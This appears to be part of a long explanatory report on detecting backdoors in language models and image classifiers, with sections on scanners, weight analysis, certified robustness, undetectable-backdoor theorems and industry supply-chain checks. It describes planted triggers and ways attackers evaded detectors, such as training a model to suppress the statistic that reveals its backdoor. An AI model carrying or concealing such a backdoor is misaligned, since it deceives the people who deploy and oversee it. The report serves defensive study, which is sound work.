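| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

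In its developers' tests, BAIT found every backdoored Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. But on Microsoft's models, it often returned other text that scored higher than the planted reply, so it needed a second language model to pick out the text that looked suspicious. ICLScan detected none of the fixed-reply backdoors unless the tester supplied the full reply.

The comparison isn't neutral, because the Microsoft team chose the backdoor, trained nearly all the models, and designed its scanner around patterns it had seen in models of this kind. BAIT's percentages also fit totals of 7 and 13 models rather than 6 and 12, so the team may have counted an extra model in each row, and a gap as small as 77% to 83% means little. ICLScan's large drop is harder to explain away. Each of the three methods did best in its own developers' tests, which is a good reason to wait for independent tests of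 Microsoft's scanner.

### Triggers defined by meaning

A trigger can also be an idea with no fixed wording. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to answer with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. Merely mentioning the books did not trigger the quotation.

In a test of whether the model would reveal its backdoor, only one of 512 outputs generated without a prompt was related to it. That output was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not itself have activated the backdoor. In Microsoft's fixed-reply models, by contrast, the exact trigger appeared in an average of 54% to 95% of outputs, depending on the model family.

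This September 2026 experiment tested only the scanner's premise that backdoored models recite their poisoned training data. Haselhorst and colleagues used a single sampling setting, kept the outputs to 30 tokens, and didn't search them for repeated fragments or try any fragments on the model. The trigger was also present in only about 5% of their training examples, compared with half of Microsoft's, which could explain some of the difference. Still, a complete run might well fail too, because the second step needs repeated text and people can express the same obsession in many ways. Microsoft's team says it studied mainly fixed triggers.

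Haselhorst and colleagues propose a different method, activation-matched finetuning. The tester takes a public model that is presumably clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect's internal values on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The tester then runs both models on a wider range of prompts and looks for disagreement. One of the two scores for a prompt $x$ is

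$$s(x) = \sum_{l} \Big(1 - \cos\big(h_l^{\text{copy}}(x),\, h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\Big),$$

where $h_l(x)$ is the list of internal values at layer $l$. The cosine is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction, so the score is zero if the models match in this respect at every layer.

Prompts close to the trigger also score highly, which gives the tester a clue to what the trigger is. The researchers ranked 518 groups of ten prompts on varied subjects. For the Voldemort model, the group about Harry Potter ranked first under one version of the score, although it didn't contain the trigger. For one of the models that the Microsoft team had downloaded, which had the same "DEPLOYMENT" trigger, groups about being deployed ranked highest. A third model gave slanted policy advice only to users who said they worked for the federal government and asked for a policy position. Separate groups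 related to each of these conditions ranked high.

The tester still has to interpret the list, because something will rank first even if the model is clean. The paper measures how well the ranking points to a known backdoor, but not how often a clean model would look suspicious. The researchers also included some groups because they were close to the triggers, although they argue that any large collection of prompts would contain similar ones. The method isn't expected to locate a trigger that is an arbitrary string of characters, because nothing is close to such a string in meaning. It also works much worse if the clean model comes from a different family.

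Haselhorst and colleagues argue that an attacker can't hide from their method without sacrificing the backdoor. They trained the Voldemort model to resemble a clean model internally, at several strengths, and the backdoor became less reliable at each one. But at one of the milder settings, the trigger still worked 48% of the time, which may be enough for an attacker. At that setting, the Harry Potter group fell from 1st place to 31st, so a tester who read only the top ten would have missed it. The researchers call this part of their work preliminary because they tried it on only one backdoor.

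Qin, Hua and colleagues studied an easier version of the problem, in which the tester knows what the backdoor does and must find what triggers it. They searched for internal features that push the model towards the known reply, then used descriptions of those features to guess the trigger. In one blind test, a researcher planted a backdoor and told a colleague only the reply, "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." The colleague worked out that the trigger was astrology combined with prophetic-sounding language.

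The method failed in more realistic settings. The team trained one model on invented documents containing the claim that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The search could make the model produce warnings about bananas, but the features it found had no clear connection to peanuts. Qin and colleagues consider their successes weak evidence, partly because the planted replies contained clues to the triggers.

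### Reading the trigger from the weights

Running a suspect model can be risky if it has access to other software. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to recover part of the trigger without running the suspect. The tester needs the base model that the suspect was fine-tuned from and a handful of clean models fine-tuned from the same base.

The method subtracts the weights of a clean model from the suspect's to get a difference $\Delta W$, and measures how strongly that difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. In simplified form, for token $k$ at one layer,

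$$\sigma(k) = \|\Delta W\, x(k)\|, \qquad z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}.$$

Here $x(k)$ is the token's internal representation when it reaches that layer, and the tester gets it by running the original model. $\mu(k)$ and $s(k)$ are the average and standard deviation of $\sigma(k)$ when the tester compares clean models with each other. A high $z$ means that fine-tuning changed how the model handles that token by an unusual amount. The comparison with clean models is necessary because much of $\sigma$ comes from the original model. Even for two unrelated clean models, the values of $\sigma$ have a correlation of 0.78.

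In Khilar's main example, the trigger is "Quartz ledger:" and the method ranks "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. The method found a token from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models tested, which covered six triggers and two model designs. Khilar chose the triggers after fixing the formula.

The method failed against attackers who adapted to it. One kept the backdoor out of the layers that the method examines and disguised the gap, and the method found 0 of 16 triggers. Another trained the model to keep the statistic that reveals the backdoor low. The method found neither of the two triggers at any strength of this training, while the backdoor still worked every time and ordinary accuracy stayed the same. The trigger still ranked first at some layers, so a longer list of candidates might include it, but Khilar hasn't measured how many false alarms that would cause. None of the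 models had much more than half a billion weights, and in TrojAI, weight analysis became less accurate on larger models.

Access to the original weights may become more important for detecting backdoors. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that a backdoor can now be planted without retraining, which leaves no poisoned training text for memorisation-based scanners to extract. Microsoft's researchers say that reliably detecting such a backdoor requires comparing the model's weights with the originals.

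### What an alert means in a large collection

Take the earlier example of a public collection with ten backdoored models among 10,000. If a scanner detects 88% of backdoored models, as Microsoft's did on fixed replies, and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones, the expected numbers of alerts are

$$10 \times 0.88 = 8.8 \ \text{true} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 9{,}990 \times 0.01 = 99.9 \ \text{false}.$$

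That is about 9 true alerts and 100 false ones, so only about one flagged model in 12 has a backdoor.

The 1% is an assumption, and the published test is too small to support it. If the true false-alarm rate is $p$, the chance of no false alarms on 13 clean models is $(1-p)^{13}$. This chance falls to 5% at

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/13} \approx 0.21.$$

A result of 0 out of 13 is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 21% at 95% confidence. At that rate, the scanner would wrongly flag more than 2,000 models in the collection. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the team would need to scan about 300 clean models similar to those in the collection, with no false alarms.

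Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that false alarms are unlikely because the scanner flags a fragment only if it substantially changes the model's behaviour. That is plausible, but one of the 13 clean models came close to the threshold because the fragment "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its replies to different questions unusually similar. A collection of thousands of models may well contain some clean ones that exceed the threshold in the same way.

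False alerts are easier to investigate with this scanner than with a detector that returns only a probability, because each alert includes a phrase to try. Someone could reasonably check 109 models by hand, though probably not 2,000. Trying the phrase shows whether it changes the model's behaviour, but not whether anyone planted it. Natural trojans cause the same difficulty in image classifiers.

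In this example, if the scanner doesn't flag a model, the chance that the model has a backdoor falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 8,000. But that calculation uses the 88% detection rate, which Microsoft measured on one fixed phrase that appeared in half of the models' fine-tuning examples. If the ten backdoors are triggered by ideas, or if somebody planted them without retraining, the scanner might miss all ten, and the chance would stay at about one in 1,000.

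## What can be proved about robustness and hidden backdoors

A successful attack proves that a model is fragile, but a failed one doesn't prove that it is robust. That takes a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated budget alters the model's answer on a given input. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which somebody has such a guarantee. If $R_C$ is the certified accuracy, $R$ the true robust accuracy and $R_A$ the accuracy that remains after an attack, then

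$$R_C \le R \le R_A.$$

Inputs in the gap between $R_C$ and $R_A$ are those that nobody has managed either to break or to certify.

A linear model can be certified with one line of arithmetic. An $\ell_2$ change of size 1 can lower the toy model's stop-sign score of 0.30 by at most 2.29, so no change smaller than 0.30/2.29, or about 0.13, can flip the answer. Neural networks have no such formula, so researchers either turn the network into a different classifier that is easier to certify or use a program to work through the network's arithmetic.

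### Randomized smoothing

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) build a new classifier from an ordinary one. The new classifier adds random noise to each of many copies of an image, runs the ordinary model on every copy, and returns the most common class. The noise is normally distributed, with standard deviation $\sigma$ on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. They train the ordinary model on noisy images because it would otherwise classify them poorly.

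Let $p_A$ be the probability that the ordinary model assigns a noisy copy to the most common class, and $p_B$ the probability for the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every change with an $\ell_2$ size below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

(This $R$ is a radius, not the robust accuracy above.) The function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the radius is

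$$R = 0.25 \times (2.33 + 2.33) \approx 1.16.$$

The proof works because changing the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap. In the worst case, all the copies the model gets wrong lie on the side towards which the attacker moves the image. Even then, a change of size $s$ leaves the top class with at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - s/\sigma)$ of the votes. In the example, the top class keeps at least 63% of the votes after a change of size 1, and it keeps its majority up to size 1.16. The proof doesn't depend on the ordinary model's design, so it applies to networks of any size.

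Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the tester estimates it. Cohen and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each image and computed a lower bound on $p_A$ that holds with 99.9% confidence. Using fewer copies lowers the bound, even when the same share of them agree. If 99 of 100 copies agree, the bound is about 0.91 and the radius in the example shrinks to 0.67, whereas if 99,000 of 100,000 agree, the radius is 1.15. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. A prediction from 100 copies, without a certificate, took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier gave no answer for 12% of images because the vote was too close.

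More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the picture, as the ImageNet results show:

| Certified $\ell_2$ radius | Noise $\sigma$ | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

Each certificate covers one image, one measure of size and one smoothed classifier, but not the ordinary model underneath. There is up to a 0.1% chance that it is wrong. The white sticker of 20 by 20 pixels from the first section has an $\ell_2$ size of 20, far larger than every radius in the table. RobustBench's ImageNet budget of 4/255 per colour value allows changes with an $\ell_2$ size of up to about 6.1 on a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, so even a radius of 3.0 doesn't cover all of them.

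A certificate also guarantees only that the model's answer is stable, not that it is correct. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, points out that an image may already be an adversarial example when the model receives it, in which case the certificate applies to the wrong class. Testers can identify such cases by checking the labels, but inputs to a deployed model have no labels.

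### Formal verification

Formal verification analyzes the network itself. A typical verifier starts with the range of values each pixel may take, calculates the range of values each layer can produce, and checks whether any wrong class could score highest. If the ranges are too wide to give an answer, it splits the problem into smaller cases and repeats the calculation on each. It ends with a proof, a counterexample or a timeout.

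Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, compare 13 such tools. The largest network in the competition had 138 million weights, and the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled all 18 problems on it, some of which let only a single pixel change. Architecture can matter more than size. On two tiny vision transformers with at most 76,000 weights, the winner proved robustness in 123 of 200 cases at a budget of only 1/255. (The organisers of that test had removed the easiest cases.)

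Networks that are easy to verify tend to be less accurate. One CIFAR-10 model, trained to make verification easier, has an ordinary accuracy of 57.19% and a certified accuracy of 35.49% against perturbations of up to 8/255. The verifier ran out of time on another 1.34% of images, so the true robust accuracy is between 35.49% and 36.83%. The RobustBench leader at the same perturbation size is far more accurate, both with and without an attack, but nobody has proved how much of its robust accuracy would survive a better attack.

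Verifiers can have bugs. The organisers penalised the fourth-placed tool for 94 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner for one. The winner's mistake was in a test with deliberately hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but real models round their numbers, which can change the answer for inputs very close to a class boundary.

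Current methods can prove little about language models. The largest network in the competition is about half the size of the smallest language model in Microsoft's scanner tests. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), verification methods still apply only to small networks, and most defences for language models have no provable guarantees. A proof would also need a mathematical description of which edits preserve a sentence's meaning, and no one has a good one.

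### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The best-known theorem about backdoors, from *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), concerns a company that pays an untrusted supplier to train a classifier. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the supplier can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find. With a secret key, the supplier can then change the classifier's answer on any input by altering that input slightly.

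"Undetectable" has an exact meaning here. Let $h$ be an honestly trained model and $\tilde{h}$ a backdoored one, and let $D$ be any test that outputs 1 for a suspicious model. The backdoor is undetectable if

$$\big|\Pr[D(\tilde{h}) = 1] - \Pr[D(h) = 1]\big|$$

is negligible for every efficient $D$, meaning every test whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Any efficient detector would therefore have a ROC-AUC of almost exactly 0.5 on such models.

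The paper contains two main results, and they differ in what the tester can see:

- If the tester can only send queries, the supplier can backdoor any classifier. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on them. Without the key, the tester can't efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. However, someone who reads the model's full description may be able to see that it has a backdoor.
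- If the tester has all the weights and the training data, the proof covers only certain networks with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed. It assumes that certain problems are hard to solve, including the lattice problems behind new encryption standards. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call this result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training.

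Later work has extended and qualified the second result. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a similar result for a class of deep networks, again with a random, fixed first layer. The backdoor makes very different inputs produce nearly the same output, and even a tester with unlimited computing power could hardly detect it. The paper also notes that in one of the 2022 constructions, people without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides, so that backdoor gives the supplier little advantage even though it is well hidden.

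The 2022 theorem also limits robustness certification. Suppose a training method produced perfectly robust classifiers. A malicious supplier could use it to produce a classifier that looks the same but has an adversarial example near every input. An efficient program that certified the honestly trained classifier and rejected the other would be a backdoor detector, which the theorem shows is impossible. For such classifiers, a sound verifier must therefore either fail to certify the honestly trained one too or take an impractical amount of time.

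### What the theorem leaves open about ordinary backdoors

The theorem shows only that some backdoors are undetectable. It doesn't cover poisoning methods such as BadNets, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues expect that data poisoning would probably leave detectable traces. The high scores in the TrojAI trials are therefore consistent with the theorem.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a limit on attackers who work only through the labels of poisoned data. Their attack requires the model to learn the rule that separates triggered inputs from ordinary ones. If the model can learn this rule from 1,000 labelled examples, a defender with 1,000 similar examples can learn it too by running the same training. The attacker can't use a rule that is too hard for any efficient method to learn, because the model couldn't learn it either.

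Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret rule was easy to learn, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

The proof assumes the defender has many inputs already labelled as triggered or not. Someone checking a downloaded model lacks these, though a company that has recorded many attacks on its own model is more likely to have them. The proof covers reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists, and it doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers used in training.

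### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without first checking for it, even if nobody can detect it.

The starting point is an old method for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds numbers but gives a wrong answer on a random 15% of inputs. To add $x$ and $y$, the user picks a random number $u$, asks for $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then asks for the sum of the two answers. All three answers are right at least 55% of the time. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common result, which is almost certainly correct.

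The same idea can work on a backdoored model. The defender combines the model's answers to random inputs that look ordinary, rather than relying on its answer to the suspicious input. A malicious supplier can't corrupt many of those answers without visibly lowering the model's accuracy. Randomized smoothing lacks this protection because its noisy copies all lie close to the original input, and the supplier can corrupt the model's answers throughout that neighbourhood. Smoothing can still neutralise a backdoor if the noise is much larger than the change that activates it, but a supplier who knows the noise level can design the backdoor to require a larger change.

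Combining answers this way requires a known mathematical relationship between the correct answers to different inputs. The proofs cover cases where the correct answers nearly follow a linear function, a polynomial or certain simple yes-or-no rules, such as shallow decision trees. No one knows such a relationship for photographs of road signs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could eventually work on real systems. The removal methods in TrojAI handled real image classifiers, but without a guarantee.

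### Certified defences against poisoned data

A developer who controls training can get a guarantee against poisoning. The review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) listed one provably robust training method. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) describes another approach, which splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each part, and combines their predictions by vote.

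Each poisoned example that an attacker adds ends up in only one part, so it can corrupt only one model. If 100 models vote 80 to 20 for "stop sign", each corrupted model can have changed the 60-vote lead by at most two votes, so 29 or fewer poisoned examples can't have decided the result. This is also true for a stop sign with a yellow square on it, so the guarantee covers backdoors. It doesn't cover natural trojans, which the models could learn from clean data.

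Each model in this method learns from only a small part of the data, so it is usually less accurate, and voting may not make up the loss. An attacker who poisons 0.005% of a training set of one million examples adds 50 poisoned ones. The winning class needs a lead of more than 100 votes to guarantee that those 50 don't change the result. That takes at least 101 models, each trained on less than 1% of the data, and with only 101 they would all have to agree. The method also doesn't help someone who downloads a finished model.

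### Comparing proofs with experiments

Proofs and attacks sometimes give nearly the same estimate of a model's robustness. For the CIFAR-10 model that was easy to verify, the two differ by 1.34 percentage points, so a better attack could hardly change the result for those images and that perturbation budget. Both kinds of evidence also show that making a model more robust lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs.

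In experiments, attackers who adapted to trigger inversion and to Khilar's weight-based method evaded those backdoor detectors. The 2022 theorem goes further by ruling out every efficient detector, but it applies to a much narrower set of models.

These results don't measure how likely an attack is. A worst-case theorem shows that a capable attacker could succeed under certain conditions, not how many people have the skill, access or motive. To use the white-box backdoor of 2022, for example, an attacker has to control the random numbers used in somebody else's training. A supplier with that much control may not bother with it, because an ordinary backdoor will do if the customer checks only accuracy. Similarly, a certificate guarantees that small changes to a picture won't change the model's prediction, but it doesn't show how likely an attacker is to make a large one.

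## How security teams use the tools

Companies seldom publish how they test their models. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), which draws on interviews with 22 practitioners, notes that red teaming in industry often happens in confidential settings that researchers can't observe. Most of the evidence therefore comes from people describing their own work or vendors describing their own products.

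### Interviews and surveys from 2020 to 2023

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*, interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations, most of them in security-sensitive fields such as finance and healthcare. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they didn't have the right tools to secure their machine learning systems, though the paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28. Only five of the 28 had a working knowledge of attacks on models, and six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One analyst, who was more worried about phishing and ordinary malware, said the subject looked "futuristic".

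Libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch don't protect models against manipulation, but many security analysts assumed they did. The assumption is natural for people used to conventional software, where a big company's library has usually been tested heavily for security.

When Kumar and colleagues asked organisations which single attack would hurt them most, ten chose poisoning, four chose backdoors and only two chose adversarial examples. Yet evasion attacks, which use adversarial examples, make up nearly 90% of the attacks in the tools that Owotogbe and colleagues later surveyed. Kumar and colleagues note that none of the organisations made cars or drones, which partly explains the mismatch.

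Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*. Before naming any attack, they asked which security challenges in AI were most pressing. Participants mentioned data problems 52 times, other security problems such as access control 35 times, and attacks on models 21 times. About 17% of the participants had seen somebody get around an AI system, but only five people described an attack on the model itself, and two of those doubted it was intentional.

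The participants' reasons for dismissing evasion are more useful than their ratings because they are claims about the threat model, which a company can check. Eleven said an attacker couldn't reach the model's inputs, ten said the attack didn't fit their use of AI, and seven doubted that anyone would bother. The ratings are harder to interpret because some participants were also highly concerned about an attack that Grosse and colleagues had invented, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model. The invented attack did score below the real ones.

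Only 28.7% of respondents said they had any knowledge of adversarial machine learning. Respondents as a group probably knew more about it than most practitioners, because the researchers recruited partly in online communities, including one for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox.

A second survey measured how much access outsiders really have. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, questioned 271 practitioners between April and July 2023. These are some of the answers, as shares of the whole sample:

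| Situation | Share |
|---|---|
| Outsiders can see the model and send it inputs (white-box evasion) | 4.1% |
| Outsiders can at least send inputs and see answers (black-box evasion) | 34.6% |
| Outsiders can access the training data | 6.6% |
| The company fine-tunes models made by third parties | 48.1% |

The white-box tests that produce most published robustness scores therefore matched the access that outsiders had in about one case in 25. Black-box research also fit poorly, since eight of 11 published attacks needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of participants reported a limit in that range. About 16% allowed fewer than 100 queries, and a similar share set no limit. Few default settings will match a system's real query limit, but a tester who knows the limit can set the attack to match it.

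Hardly any of the companies in this survey give outsiders access to their training data, but nearly half started from someone else's model, which may already have contained a backdoor. For those companies, an attacker's easiest route is to plant a backdoor in a model they download.

### The newest surveys

The surveys from 2026 are larger but cover model testing less. SANS Institute (2026), a security training organisation, surveyed 536 cybersecurity and IT professionals about AI and published the results in July. Backslash Security, which sponsored the survey, reports in *The 2026 SANS AI Survey* (2026) that 76% now have a role in governing AI, up from 68% a year earlier, but only 36% have a formal AI risk programme. It also reports that 63% can't see where AI is running or what it can reach, up from 56%. This matters for testing because a team has to know that the company is using a model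 before it can test it.

HiddenLayer's *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026), which draws on more than 500 security professionals, describes adversarial testing, monitoring of running systems and plans for responding to AI incidents as "uneven". HiddenLayer and Backslash both sell security products, so they benefit if readers conclude that companies are poorly protected. None of these figures can be compared with the 22 of 25 from 2020 to measure progress, because the questions and samples are too different. It is unclear how many teams run an attack library or a backdoor scanner today.

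*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) found that professionals with an education or work experience in security were more concerned about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning made no significant difference. But the study surveyed only 12 people, recruited around 2023, and ran six such tests. With six independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^6$, or about 26%. However, the finding agrees with a larger 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues, in which people who knew more about these attacks were more concerned about them.

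### One downloaded model, from hub to daily use

Suppose a company wants a language model to read job applications and recommend "interview" or "reject". It finds an open-weight model on a public hub and a small add-on file that adapts the model to recruitment. An attacker could be someone who published or altered the files, or an applicant who wants an interview.

None of the surveys describes a complete routine for checking such a model. The sequence below is a plausible one, combining published recommendations with the few steps documented in practice.

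| Step | Tools | Who can run it | Decision it can support | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Checksums, signatures, the publisher's record | Anyone who downloads the model | Accept or refuse this copy | Recommendation |
| File scan | ModelScan, PickleScan, Fickling | Anyone who has the file | Whether to open it, and on which machine | Documented practice on public hubs |
| Backdoor scan | Microsoft's scanner, BAIT, weight comparison | Engineers with the full weights and enough computing power | Investigate, or choose another model | Recommendation; published uses are mostly by researchers and vendors |
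| Attacks suited to the use | Adversarial Robustness Toolbox for images and tables; edited documents for text | Engineers together with people who know the task | Which cases the model may decide alone | Recommendation |
| System test | garak, PyRIT, Promptfoo | A red team with access to the finished application | Which data and functions the application gets | Documented practice, but details are often confidential |
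| Monitoring | Filters, logs, human review of samples | The team that runs the system | Continue, pause or replace the model | Recommendation; practice is uneven |

### Where the files came from

A checksum is a short fingerprint computed from a file. If the checksum of the company's copy matches the one the publisher posted, nobody has altered the file since then. That doesn't help if the publisher is malicious, or if an attacker has taken over the publisher's account and posted a matching checksum. A digital signature gives better evidence of who released the file, if the company can trust the signing key.

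*S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025) describes an industry meeting where one participant called it an open problem to verify that a downloaded model comes from its claimed authors and has not been tampered with. Another wanted better tracking of models' origin, development history and dependencies. This was one panel's view in 2024, but it suggests that practitioners wanted provenance checks and did not yet run them routinely.

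The check is still worth making because several backdoor detection methods compare a model with the original it was adapted from. The company should therefore record exactly which base model and version it has, and keep a copy.

### Scanning for malicious code

Python's pickle format, which many models use, stores an object as a series of instructions for rebuilding it. Loading the file runs those instructions, including any that an attacker has added. Scanners such as ModelScan read the instructions without running them. *ModelScan* (McRee, 2025) describes the tool as meant for a wide range of users, from developers and security engineers to data scientists, so scanning doesn't need a specialist.

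How well the scanners work is another matter. Nice (2026), in *Detecting AI Pickling*, a SANS research paper from March 2026, tested whether a company could rely on them to decide which outside models enter its internal collection. Nice built a set of clean and poisoned model files in three common pickle-based formats, using several families of dangerous instructions for the poisoned ones. The paper compares four tools:

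- pickletools, which lists a file's instructions one by one
- Fickling, which translates them back into readable Python code and analyses that
- ModelScan and PickleScan, which were made for scanning models

The tools could detect injected code in this collection, but some flagged harmless models too often and others missed poisoned files in particular formats. Nice concludes that a pass/fail rule based on a single tool is brittle, especially as attackers keep finding new ways to evade detection.

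Scanners that look for known dangerous functions in model files miss any that nobody has listed, while scanners that permit only known safe functions block harmless models that use something unfamiliar. Fickling's newer scanner takes the second approach, and its maker, Trail of Bits, acknowledges in *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) that it produces false positives. The company advises avoiding pickle altogether.

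*SafePickle* (2026) puts numbers on the problem. On 727 pickle files, the existing scanners ModelScan, Fickling, ClamAV and VirusTotal had F1 scores between 7.23% and 62.75%, against 90.01% for the paper's own scanner. F1 combines precision $P$, the share of flagged files that are malicious, with recall $R$, the share of malicious files that the scanner flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

A scanner that flags 50 files, 40 of them malicious, in a collection with 100 malicious files has a precision of 80%, a recall of 40% and an F1 of 53%. A low F1 can come from missed attacks or from false alarms. The comparison favours the new scanner because that scanner's developers ran the comparison.

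Running a second scanner can catch problems the first misses, but it also adds false alarms. If each scanner wrongly flags 5% of clean files, independently of the other, a company that refuses every file flagged by either one will refuse nearly 10% of clean files. A better policy is to inspect flagged files before deciding whether to refuse them, and to load even unflagged files on an isolated machine first.

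The company can avoid most of this by choosing safetensors files, which store the weights without instructions to execute. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) reports that most models on Hugging Face, the largest public hub, still used unsafe formats as of January 2025. The hub's own scanner may also miss threats, according to the study. It recommends checking that a model's authors are known and trusted, and deleting old pickle files after conversion so nobody loads them by mistake.

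Neither the scanners nor the safer format detects or removes learned backdoors, which contain no code. All four tools in Nice's comparison could correctly pass a file with such a backdoor, and converting the file to safetensors would leave the backdoor intact.

People may easily assume that a security label covers more than it does. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) surveyed 62 people, who rated how comfortable they were with short programs that load a shared model. Some of the programs differed only in whether a safety setting was on, and this clearly affected how safe participants felt. The setting restricts what code the file can run, so it is no evidence of how the model will behave.

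### Checking add-on files for backdoors

The recruitment add-on is probably a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) file. Instead of storing a new version of a weight table $W$, it stores two thin tables $B$ and $A$, and the adapted model uses

$$W' = W + BA.$$

For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a LoRA of rank 8 needs $2 \times 8 \times 4{,}096 = 65{,}536$ numbers instead of 16.8 million. LoRA files take little compute to make and are easy to share, and they can add a backdoor to a clean base model. They also make weight analysis easier for defenders, because it often depends on isolating what fine-tuning changed, and a LoRA file contains exactly that change.

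Security companies have begun to screen LoRA model files for backdoors. In *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (November 2026), CrowdStrike says its researchers developed a two-stage approach that detects backdoored LoRA models before deployment. The paper is good evidence that a large security company considers the risk worth addressing, but because CrowdStrike is describing its own work, the detection rate on other people's files needs an independent test.

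*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes a detector that examines statistical patterns in an add-on's weights without running the model. On three base models with 2 to 3 billion weights, it cleanly separated poisoned files from harmless ones. The triggers included rare words and contexts. However, the detector first needs examples of harmless files, and the researchers used 400 for each base model. A company could collect add-ons from a hub, but it would have to assume that they were clean and resembled the one being tested.

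The alternative is to run the model on a set of test prompts and look for unusual answers. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* reports that this approach perfectly separates backdoored adapters from clean ones if the prompts include words closely related to the trigger. The company checking a recruitment add-on doesn't know the trigger, so it could try names of universities, employers and qualifications and still not include a word close enough to it.

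AI agents may take over part of this work. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that agents based on frontier models can identify anomalous edits to a model's weights. This would let companies without a specialist inspect weights. However, an anomalous edit isn't proof of a backdoor, because ordinary fine-tuning also changes weights. Someone still has to find out what the edit does.

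Backdoored models are presumably rare, so most alerts from any of these scanners are likely to be false, and a pass lowers the risk only slightly. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that nobody can check model weights entry by entry or roll them back to a clean state, and calls for removal methods that provide verifiable evidence of success. Until such methods exist, a company that gets a credible alert and has other models to choose from should generally pick another model rather than try to repair the flagged one.

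### Attacks that fit the job

A standard image attack is useless for testing the recruitment model because it changes pixel values by a small amount, such as 8/255, and applicants can't change a CV that way. General-purpose probes such as garak's don't fit either, because they mostly test for harmful or forbidden replies, not incorrect "interview" decisions.

A company that uses a model to screen job applications has to write part of the test itself. It could take 500 past applications and list edits that leave the qualifications unchanged, such as rewording a sentence or reordering the jobs. If at least one permitted edit changes the recommendation for 30 of the 500, the attack success rate is 6%, and the company might decide that a person should read every application near the borderline. Recruiters need to approve the list, because an engineer may not notice that "assisted with" and "led"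 describe different qualifications.

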